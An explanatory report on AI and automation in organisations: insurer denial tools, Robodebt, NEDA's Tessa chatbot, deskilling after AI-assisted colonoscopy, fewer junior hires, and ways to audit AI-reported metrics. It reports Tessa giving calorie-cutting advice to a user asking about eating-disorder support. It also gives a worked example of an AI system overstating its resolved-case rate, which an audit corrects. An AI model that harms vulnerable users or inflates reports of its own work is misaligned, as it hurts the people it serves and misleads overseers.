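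Figures from the other two insurers suggest that the motive to deny care did not depend on AI. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the cost of such care and how to justify denials. The Senate staff could not determine how much Humana used predictive technology. At CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, an internal presentation estimated that automating up to 174,000 approvals would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 each. The company's 225,000 denials of similar requests had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,000 each. If CVS judged a system by total savings, denials would count for much more than quick approvals.

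In April 2021, CVS introduced an AI program to reduce spending on nursing facilities and expected it to save about $4 million a year. Seven months later, the company projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years. The AI made an existing policy more profitable, which gave CVS a reason to extend it.

Insurers may also have lost the cooperation of some hospitals. In a March 2024 survey that the Senate report cites, 19% of health systems had stopped accepting at least one Medicare Advantage plan in the previous year. A measure of an insurer's savings from denials would leave out the burden on members who then have to find another hospital.

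### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, is suing UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. Lokken broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died. Potter reports that by late September 2026, almost three years after the case began, the suit had survived a major legal challenge and UnitedHealth had been forced to hand over internal information. Humana faces a similar class action over the same tool.

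The case is best known for the claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, if 10,000 patients receive denials, 20 appeal and 18 win. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the other 9,980 denials were probably right more often than those 20, though the appeals alone can't show how much more often.

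Few patients appeal denials, so an insurer can save money on wrong ones. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare group discussed using machine learning to identify the denials that patients were likely to appeal. Its stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier. The Senate staff suspected that the company would correct the denials likely to be appealed and leave other wrongful ones in place. A company could check for this by reviewing a random sample of unappealed denials.

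Insurers can also use AI to record more diagnoses. Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Used 'Aggressive' Medicare Strategy* (2026) covers a separate Senate report, which found that the company used a large workforce, supported by AI, to capture diagnoses that raise its Medicare payments. A patient could therefore look sicker in the records that determine the insurer's income while the insurer uses a different system to find ways to shorten the patient's care.

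### A crude target that saved lives

Kelman and Friedman found no harm of the same kind in national data on England's four-hour emergency target, although the target seems a likely cause of it. The target covers everyone from a patient with a cut finger to one with a stroke. In weeks when hospitals missed it, they faced fines of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what they earned from an average emergency visit. Computer systems tracked every patient against the clock and changed the colour of a name as the limit approached.

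Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, also examined whether patients died. They analysed 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013 and linked them to death records. They could not simply compare patients with and without the target, because they had no reliable waiting times from before it and it applied to every English hospital.

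Gruber and colleagues instead used the pattern of departures. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), a summary from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, where two of the researchers worked, reports that more than 10% of patients left the department in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to waits well below and well above four hours to estimate how many patients would have left at each time without the target. They used the same method to estimate what treatment and deaths would have been. They also adjusted for the change in who leaves before four hours, since the target hurries patients who would have stayed longer, and these patients tend to be sicker.

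A cluster like this could come from staff writing down false times. If staff had invented many of the times, some final digits would probably have appeared more often than others. The researchers found that less than 1% of records were likely to be wrong. They did find distorted decisions:

| Effect on patients whose waits the target influenced | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Average time in the department | 21 minutes less (8%) |
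| Admissions to hospital | 12% more |
| Inpatient costs | 5% more |
| Deaths within 30 days | 14% fewer |
| Deaths within a year | 3% fewer |

Many of the extra admissions were placeholders that ended patients' recorded waits but led to little additional treatment. Even so, the IFS estimates that the target prevented about 15,000 deaths in 2012–13, at a cost per year of life in line with treatments that the NHS routinely funds. Neither the placeholder admissions nor the waiting times would have shown this fall in deaths, so judging the target by either alone would have been misleading.

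Two comparisons by Gruber and colleagues suggest that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved lives. Patients with more serious diagnoses had larger reductions in waiting time but no larger rise in admissions, and their death rates fell most. On days when the wards were crowded, the target caused fewer extra admissions but cut waits by about as much as usual, and it prevented about as many deaths. The benefits were largest for conditions that need quick treatment, such as sepsis and stroke, and there was no benefit for several cancers, where a few minutes matter much less.

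The estimates depend on staff not having systematically chosen healthier patients to hurry. The hurried patients were similar to the others in age and in how often they had come by ambulance, but they had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the true reduction in deaths larger than the estimate. Later work also supports the link between waiting and death. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) discusses a study of two years of complete English data and earlier Canadian research. Gruber and colleagues reported the same 21 minutes and 14% when the Review of Economics and Statistics published their study in 2023.

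This estimate assumes that the four-hour limit disappears overnight while staffing and technology stay the same, so it leaves out slower changes, such as clinicians losing skills they no longer practise. It also comes from years when most hospitals were close to meeting the target, so it may not apply to later conditions. By December 2019, hospitals were dealing with only 79.8% of patients within four hours.

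The waiting-time target probably helped because waiting is dangerous for some patients, so the measure was close to the goal. How staff could meet it also mattered. An emergency doctor with ten minutes left could order another test or admit the patient, so the pressure tended to add care, whereas a reviewer can meet a limit on days of rehabilitation only by ending care.

Spare capacity may also have helped. The researchers thought hospitals had little need to slow down care for other patients, partly because serious cases often had a senior doctor in reserve who could step in at busy times. A scheduler that filled every senior doctor's day would remove that reserve, and the four-hour target might do more harm.

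### Robodebt and the missing check

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what happened when a government removed human checks from a decision in order to save money. The scheme compared two databases, did some division and sent out letters, all without machine learning.

People who receive income support in Australia report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office holds annual figures. Robodebt took a person's annual income and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the second half. Their annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. They truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the averaging makes it look as if they hid A$13,000 and owe a debt.

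The government projected that the package of measures containing the scheme would save A$1.5 billion over five years, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. Before Robodebt, staff had treated a mismatch between the two databases as a reason to look into a case, and had concentrated on the strongest cases, according to the extracts in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Under Robodebt, the mismatch itself was treated as proof of a debt.

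By late 2016, the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, the Law Society Journal reports. It was attempting about as many interventions in a week as it had previously made in a year, according to Information Age. Spending an hour checking each notice would have required more than 500 full-time staff, so the projected savings depended on not checking them.

Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, according to The New Daily (2023). After a 2019 ruling that the scheme was unlawful, the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement. The scheme was meant to save money, but its final cost to the government was about A$565 million, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

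Before the ruling, the main financial figures could look like success because money recovered counted as a saving whether or not the person had owed it. A person who paid because they could no longer find old payslips improved the figures as much as one who had cheated, just as a customer who gives up improves a chatbot's containment rate.

Recipients noticed the errors first, because the letters contradicted what they knew about their own lives. Staff were also affected, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended real consultation with frontline employees and better ways for them to report problems. According to AIhub, the losses became known only because the people affected and their advocates fought for years. The scheme had removed the employees who might have found the errors in individual cases, so recipients had to find them themselves.

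The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It blamed people and agencies as well as the method. A clerk who averaged incomes by hand would have produced the same kind of false debts, so the rule was a failure of policy. But the clerk would have produced far fewer of them, and might have telephoned someone before sending the letter. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the commission found that the automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did".

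A more capable system could have been better or worse, depending on how the department trained it. A model trained on the results of the department's earlier manual reviews might have learned that people with irregular work rarely owe anything, while one rewarded for money recovered might have learned which people pay without arguing.

The commission also asked the government to record the assumptions behind projected savings, give people a clear way to challenge automated decisions, publish the algorithms for independent experts to examine, and consider creating a body to audit them. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle.

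An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) argues that nothing has changed since on the legal framework or the audit body. It describes newer automated assessments in which a request for review, even to a tribunal, can lead only to another assessment and another decision by the system. Robodebt removed the person who looked at a case before the decision. If the article's description is right, the newer programs instead prevent the person who reviews a case afterwards from changing the result. Experts quoted in the article say that the assessments are already producing inaccurate outcomes, though it is too early to know how many.

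### The eating disorders helpline

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) ran a helpline for more than 20 years. In its last full year, nearly 70,000 people used it, or about 190 a day. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* reports that the helpline had five or six paid staff, two supervisors and between 90 and 165 volunteers at any time. Many volunteers had recovered from eating disorders themselves.

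By its own measures, the helpline was struggling to meet demand, which had more than doubled during the COVID-19 pandemic. It could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and messages could go unanswered for 6 to 11 days. More callers were also suicidal or describing abuse. NEDA's managers said volunteers without crisis training should not handle these cases, and that legal duties to report abuse had raised the charity's risks and insurance costs.

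On March 31, 2023, four days after staff formally notified NEDA of their vote to form a union, NEDA told them it would close the helpline and move to a chatbot called Tessa. NEDA denied any connection. Either way, a chatbot that answered at once would have cut the response time from days to seconds, but that figure would not have reflected the loss of the people who had answered the helpline.

Researchers had designed Tessa to lead people through a course on body image. In a small study, worry about weight and shape fell more among college students who used it than in a comparison group, even after six months. Tessa was a fixed program that chose from answers its designers had written, and another study by the team found that it could miss warning signs. When one user gave "Don't eat" as a healthy eating goal, Tessa replied with congratulations. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who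 led its development, did not consider it an open-ended listening service like the helpline.

The chatbot, Tessa, failed within weeks. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that it recommended losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than the body uses. Maxwell published the advice and sent NEDA screenshots, and NEDA took Tessa offline less than 24 hours later.

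Cass, the company that operated Tessa, had added generative AI to it in a systems upgrade the year before, which let it write new answers. NEDA said it had never known about the change and would not have approved it, while Cass said the contract covered it. The generative feature explains how Tessa came to write diet advice, but not everything that went wrong. Months earlier, another charity's director had complained that Tessa was telling users to choose "healthy" snacks. Cass said those words came from the fixed script, and Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written them. Nobody seems to have been clearly responsible for knowing what the chatbot could say.

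Even a perfect version of Tessa could not have replaced the helpline, because it was a course and could not offer contact with someone who had been ill and recovered. NEDA's decision to close the service therefore caused the loss of the volunteers, while the diet advice resulted from failures in the technology and in NEDA's and Cass's supervision. NEDA later said that it had made its decisions about the helpline and Tessa separately and had not meant to suggest that Tessa could offer the same human connection. But its March 31 email had described a "pivot" from the helpline to Tessa. One volunteer asked why NEDA could not keep both and have the chatbot send people in crisis to a human.

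People who needed help could still call another charity, the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, which took over NEDA's old phone number and staffs its line with licensed therapists. In *Helpline Acquisition & Expanded Services* (2023), the charity reported 75% more calls than a year earlier and said that it had hired more therapists and extended its hours. Callers may now get more expert help than NEDA's volunteers could give, at least on weekdays between 9 am and 7 pm. A charity that closes a service can rely on another charity in this way only if the other has kept enough capacity to take the calls.

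## Does automating routine work erode expertise that organizations will need?

Automating routine work can erode expertise, but researchers have not yet shown how often it does or how long the loss lasts. Experienced staff may get worse at work that a machine now does. Juniors may never learn it, because organizations hire fewer of them or give them less of the work they used to learn from. One study found that after Polish doctors began using AI, they detected fewer precancerous growths when working without it, but later studies found no such decline. American employers are hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI, but economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

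### Hard cases and little practice

Engineers automating a plant usually choose the tasks they understand best. The operators keep the rest, which often means watching the system and taking over when it fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this can make the operators' job harder.

An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching a computer run the process may perform like a beginner. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual just when they are out of practice.

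Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades, because people learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on skills that their operators had learned under manual control, and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills. Such a plant could run well for years but gradually lose its ability to handle a crisis as the original operators retired, with no change in its cost per tonne.

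Watching is also hard, because even highly motivated people can't pay close attention to a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Some plants made operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for judging those decisions.

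Bainbridge drew on earlier studies of operators and did not measure how much skill operators at any plant had lost. Skill loss is easier to measure in medicine, because some medical skills have a standard score.

### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The usual measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

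In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It then turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the system arrived. The comparison excluded each clinic's first 100 examinations after the change, while doctors were getting used to the system.

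| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

Doctors using AI did no better than they had before it arrived, and possibly worse, although that difference could be due to chance. A clinic that compared only the last two rows would still conclude that AI had raised detection by about three points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in the same way, because doctors in those trials may have become worse at working without it.

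The clinics also became much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which made room for more patients from the waiting lists, and examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who thought that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors had perhaps just changed their habits, which may be much easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

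Two other details weaken the result a little. The two clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as we would expect if their first three months had been unusually good. Doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, though these were rare enough that the study could easily have missed a change. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, but the fall remained after adjusting for age and sex.

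### Replies and later studies

In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors may shift their effort. If AI reliably spots growths, an endoscopist might spend less time scanning each image and more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. In another letter published with it, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried more about trainees, who might wait for the AI's markings and never learn to search systematically. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, which trials would have to test.

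A Norwegian trial has since done part of that work. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers recorded how often each doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

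| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse at the end than at the start.

The trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their first and last phases were almost a year and a half apart on average, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss caused by AI. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

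Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the effect might be temporary. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), makes this explanation less convincing. It examined a hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. But doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, so this study could also have missed a loss.

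Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later scored better on quality measures, but they studied only six doctors. Overall, one study with serious confounders found a loss of skill and two larger ones didn't. These studies provide weak evidence that AI quickly ruins experts' skills, and little evidence about doctors who use AI for every examination for ten years.

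### Fewer jobs for young workers

A company can also lose expertise if it stops hiring the people who would replace its experts, even if the current experts remain as skilled as before. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), whose results were first published in August 2025 and now extend to June 2026. They used records on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from ADP, a large American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, then compared employment in the more exposed and less exposed ones.

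Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three fifths it rose by about 10%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore say that young workers' employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs. The gap was 15% in July 2025. They found no comparable gap for older workers, and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

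Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it mainly to help with their own work.

### AI, interest rates or overhiring

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) think higher interest rates explain the decline in young workers' employment better than AI does. The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022. Job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked that March and April, before ChatGPT existed, and fell for the rest of the year. Many of these jobs are in finance, information and professional services, which are sensitive to the cost of borrowing. In software engineering and customer service, almost half of the decline in young workers' employment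 had happened by June 2023, when few companies could have reorganized their work around AI.

They also explain why a general hiring freeze would look like a problem for the young. Imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If nobody is hired or dismissed for a year, the 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the group aged 22 to 25, and no new 22-year-olds join it, so it shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues replace the workers who leave them.

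This explains why young workers suffer most when hiring slows, but not why hiring slowed more in exposed occupations. For that, Iscenko and Curto Millet rely on interest rates. In a reply, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, accept that rates affect employment in general but doubt that they account for the unusually large fall among beginners. Their payroll study tests this by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, with adjustments for other differences between them:

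| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Working from home | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a college education | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, although the measure comes from research that Iscenko and Curto Millet cite to support their own argument. Adjusting for education weakens the AI explanation more, because it halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the remainder could be due to chance. Something other than AI may have reduced demand for young graduates. But if AI mainly takes over work that graduates do, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. They also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which gives the AI explanation some support.

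Fortune (2026) lists other possible causes, including overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic. Overhiring probably isn't the main cause, since the gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Exposed occupations had also returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other occupations by November 2022, so the later decline took them below it.

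Higher interest rates probably explain much of the early slowdown, but they explain less well why the gap was still growing in June 2026, long after rates had peaked. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

The cause of the drop in junior hiring matters less for an organization's future expertise than it does in this dispute. A junior whom a company didn't hire in 2023 because borrowing was expensive will be missing from its senior staff in 2033, just like one it didn't hire because of AI. The cause does affect whether hiring recovers, because lower interest rates would not bring back jobs that AI now does.

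### The Missing Junior Loop

Catalini and colleagues treat expertise as something people build by doing routine work. In what they call the "Missing Junior Loop," a company automates that work because it is cheap and easy to check. Fewer beginners then get the practice that would have made them experts, so years later the company has fewer people who can check what its AI systems do.

Suppose a company has 40 senior engineers and loses 10% of them every year. It hires four juniors a year, who each take five years to become senior, so it replaces everyone who leaves. AI then takes over half of the juniors' work, and the company starts hiring only two a year:

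| Years after the change | Senior engineers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 32 |
| 15 | 27 |
| 20 | 24 |
| Long run | 20 |

The company saves money on salaries from the first year, and for five years it has as many senior engineers as before, because juniors it had already hired are still finishing their training. If it notices the shortage in year 10 and goes back to hiring four juniors a year, the number of senior engineers continues to fall until year 15, when the first of the larger groups finishes training.

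The company could instead hire senior engineers from its competitors, but this stops working if those competitors have all made the same cut. A company that trains juniors also risks losing them to one that doesn't, so each company has a reason to leave the training to others.

So far, the payroll data fit only the first step of the loop. Too little time has passed since 2022 for a shortage of experts to appear. Some of the work that juniors have lost may also have taught them little. If the company still hires trainees, one who no longer copies figures between spreadsheets could spend the time sitting in on client meetings.

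### When AI helps people learn

A study of customer support agents by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggests that AI can also build skill. Less experienced agents gained the most from an AI assistant, and those with two months of experience who used it performed about as well as agents with more than six months who did not.

That could simply mean the assistant was doing the difficult part for them. But the assistant sometimes failed, and during these outages agents who had used it still handled conversations faster than they had before they got it, especially if they had used it for a long time. They seem to have learned something from its suggestions, although speed during a short outage doesn't show how well they would handle an unusual complaint.

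The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists got no such lasting benefit. One possible reason is that the support assistant showed agents a complete reply, which they could read, compare with their own idea and use again, while the colonoscopy system drew a box around a growth, which shows a doctor where to look this time but not how to search. Bainbridge similarly suggested in 1983 that the display that is easiest to use may not be the best for learning, because people remember information better when they have had to think about it.

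AI can also supply practice directly. Catalini and colleagues expect simulated practice to shorten the time people need to master a skill. A trainee engineer might handle 50 simulated failures in a month, even if real ones occur only twice a year. Bainbridge warned that no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Faster training also can't make up for hiring too few trainees. If the company above trained its engineers in half the time but hired only two a year, it would still end up with 20.

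### Skills that people may never need again

The strongest argument against worrying about lost expertise is that AI keeps improving, so people may not need the skills they lose. Few accountants can still add long columns of figures quickly by hand, and nobody tries to preserve the skill. Van de Sande and colleagues also compare AI in medicine with calculators and autopilots, but they want doctors to keep practising without AI so that they can still detect growths on their own.

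The Polish figures show how a hospital's patients could be better off as a group even if its doctors did lose skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. With the same gain, doctors who used to detect adenomas in 28.4% of examinations would reach 36.5% with AI. If their rate without it fell to 22.4%, patients as a group would still benefit as long as the AI worked in more than 43% of examinations, and a working system should far exceed that. But in the Polish clinics the rate with AI was only 25.3%, so overall detection would stay below 28.4% however often the AI worked. Whether patients benefit overall therefore depends first on how much better doctors perform with AI than they used to without it.

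Whether organizations will need the expertise also depends on what happens when the system fails. If a colonoscopy clinic's AI breaks down, the clinic can usually postpone the examination. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and inexpensive, and nobody needs the skill to take over there. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so someone or something has to keep it stable. If a failure develops within seconds, even a skilled person is too slow, and Bainbridge thought engineers should provide a reliable automatic response or not build the plant. Human skill is most valuable when stopping is difficult or expensive but people have minutes or hours to act.

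The other reason to keep a skill is to check the AI's work. Some results are easy to check without it. For example, a laboratory can test whether a growth that the AI marked is an adenoma. But a growth that both the AI and the doctor missed doesn't get tested, and may be discovered only years later as a cancer. To find out sooner how many growths the AI misses, the hospital needs a second examination by someone who is good at finding them. If these checks eventually stop finding errors, the hospital may be able to do without most of its experts, but it needs some of them to do the checks.

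An organization has to decide how many juniors to hire before it knows how good AI will be when they finish training. If the company with 40 engineers keeps hiring four juniors a year and AI soon makes their skills unnecessary, it will have paid for training it didn't need. If it hires two and AI improves more slowly than it expected, it will wait at least five years for the engineers it is missing.

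## How can lost capacity be detected before it causes a failure?

An organization can often detect lost capacity early, but only if it starts looking before the AI system arrives. If it waits, it will have no record of how well things worked without AI, and the people who knew may have left. Once the system is in use, the organization can audit work that the system reports as finished, compare teams that use the system with teams that don't, and practise working with the AI switched off. These methods find common problems fairly well, but they are poor at finding rare failures and may take years to reveal a slow decline.

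### A sequence for Eastgate

Suppose Eastgate plans to let an AI agent reduce the cost of a tutoring hour. It could prepare in six steps:

1. List what the metric omits. Cost per hour leaves out the notes tutors write for each other, the help they give new colleagues and the accuracy of the children's records.
2. Record a baseline for those things before the agent starts work.
3. Choose audit measures. An audit measure is an independent measure of the same goal that carries no reward and that nobody optimizes, such as a reading test given by outsiders.
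4. Keep a comparison group of tutors or branches that the agent doesn't manage.
5. Test capacity directly, for example by having staff run a day's timetable without the agent.
6. Decide in advance which results will stop the rollout.

Staff are the best source for the list, because much of what they do isn't recorded. If every tutor kept a diary for two weeks, Eastgate would probably discover how they use the three hours a week that its calendar shows as free. The list will still be incomplete, since people forget jobs they do without thinking, and the value of some reserves becomes clear only in an emergency. A reading test or a comparison group can partly make up for this, because it can reveal a decline even if nobody thought to list the cause.

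If possible, Eastgate should record the baseline before staff hear about the plan, because they may change how they work once they know. The Polish colonoscopy study could find a fall in detection only because it had figures from before AI was introduced.

Researchers have already used several of these methods on AI systems. Others come from schools, charities and industry:

| Method | Uses so far |
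|---|---|
| Random assignment | AI in customer support, hiring and breast cancer screening |
| Staggered rollout | AI in customer support |
| Tests with the AI switched off | AI in colonoscopy |
| Audit measures | School tests, AI in customer support and breast cancer screening |
| A limit fixed in advance | AI in breast cancer screening |
| Searches for manipulated figures | School exams, hospital waiting times, charity accounts |
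| Routine drills, near-miss reports, maintenance backlogs | Aviation, engineering and other industries |

The whole sequence appears to be untested as a way to catch hollowing out.

### Rewarded and unrewarded school tests

Schools provide the most thorough evidence on audit measures. When schools face penalties for poor results on one test, researchers can check whether pupils also improve on a penalty-free test of the same subject. If scores rise on both, pupils have probably learned more. If scores rise only on the test with penalties, part of the gain may be score inflation, which *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) defines as an increase larger than the improvement in pupils' mastery of the subject.

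Chicago introduced such penalties in 1996–97. Pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade needed a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a grade, and a school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, compared Chicago with other large midwestern cities without a similar policy. The policy seemed to raise Iowa test scores by about 0.35 standard deviations in maths and 0.25 in reading. The maths gain would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 64th.

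Chicago's pupils also took a state test that carried no penalties for them or their schools. Jacob found no comparable jump in scores on that test and, after adjusting for earlier trends, estimated that the policy had slightly lowered them.

*High Stakes in Chicago*, Jacob's Education Next summary of the research, reports that the share of correct answers on the Iowa test rose by about 7 percentage points for number concepts and computation, but by only 4.3 for problem-solving. Computation carried a lot of weight on the test and is relatively easy to teach. Scores in science and social studies, which did not affect a pupil's promotion or a school's probation, grew more slowly than those in maths and reading, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

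Chicago's pupils may still have learned something useful. The state test put more weight on problem-solving, so pupils who had become better at arithmetic had less opportunity to show it. They may also have tried harder on the Iowa test and stopped making an effort on the state test. Their state scores continued to rise in absolute terms, as they had before the policy. A gap between two measures is good evidence of inflation only if both cover the same goal and people have similar reasons to do their best on each.

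Other states had similar gaps in the 1990s. In Texas, results on the state test affected graduation and sometimes teachers' pay. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared scores on that test with scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which carries no such consequences. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on racial or ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on the national one. In Kentucky, fourth graders' reading scores on the state test rose sharply from 1992 to 1994 while their national scores slipped. Daniel Koretz called the state gains "bogus" in an interview with Education Week (2008).

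Later evidence is more favourable to school accountability. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) reviews studies that used the national test as their outcome, including one in which accountability raised maths scores in elementary schools by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Coaching for a state test can't easily explain gains on a different test. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) reports that state scores rose faster than national ones between 2009 and 2024, by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. The two trends correlated at 0.74 to 0.83, so states that improved on one test usually improved on the other.

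The national test is also imperfect, because it typically reaches only about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade. Reardon and colleagues estimate that, as a result, more than half of the variation in its two-year trends is noise. They get a better estimate of progress by combining national and state scores, after correcting the state scores because they tend to run high. A charity with a small audit and a large set of routine figures could combine them in the same way.

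### Auditing cases that an AI system calls resolved

A company that handles complaints can use a similar comparison. Suppose an AI system reports that it resolved 95% of its cases, while staff report 90%. Auditors pick 400 "resolved" cases at random from each group and contact the customers. They find that 12% of the AI system's cases and 3% of the staff's are still unresolved. For each group,

corrected rate = reported rate × (1 − share of audited cases still unresolved)

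| | AI system | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as resolved | 95% | 90% |
| Audited cases still unresolved | 48 of 400 (12%) | 12 of 400 (3%) |
| Corrected rate | 83.6% | 87.3% |

The AI system looked five points better than the staff, but the audit suggests it was 3.7 points worse. Chance affects which cases the auditors pick, so the gap needs a margin of error. If p is the share of audited cases still unresolved and n is the number audited, the standard error of a corrected rate is

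reported rate × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

This gives 1.54 points for the AI system and 0.77 for the staff. Squaring the two, adding them and taking the square root gives 1.72 points for the gap, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.4. The 95% interval for the gap therefore runs from about 0.3 to 7.1 points. If the auditors had checked only 100 cases from each group and found the same percentages, the interval would have run from about −3 to 10 points, and they couldn't have told which group did better. The calculation assumes that cases reported as unresolved really were unresolved, and that each group handled so many cases that its reported rate has almost no sampling error.

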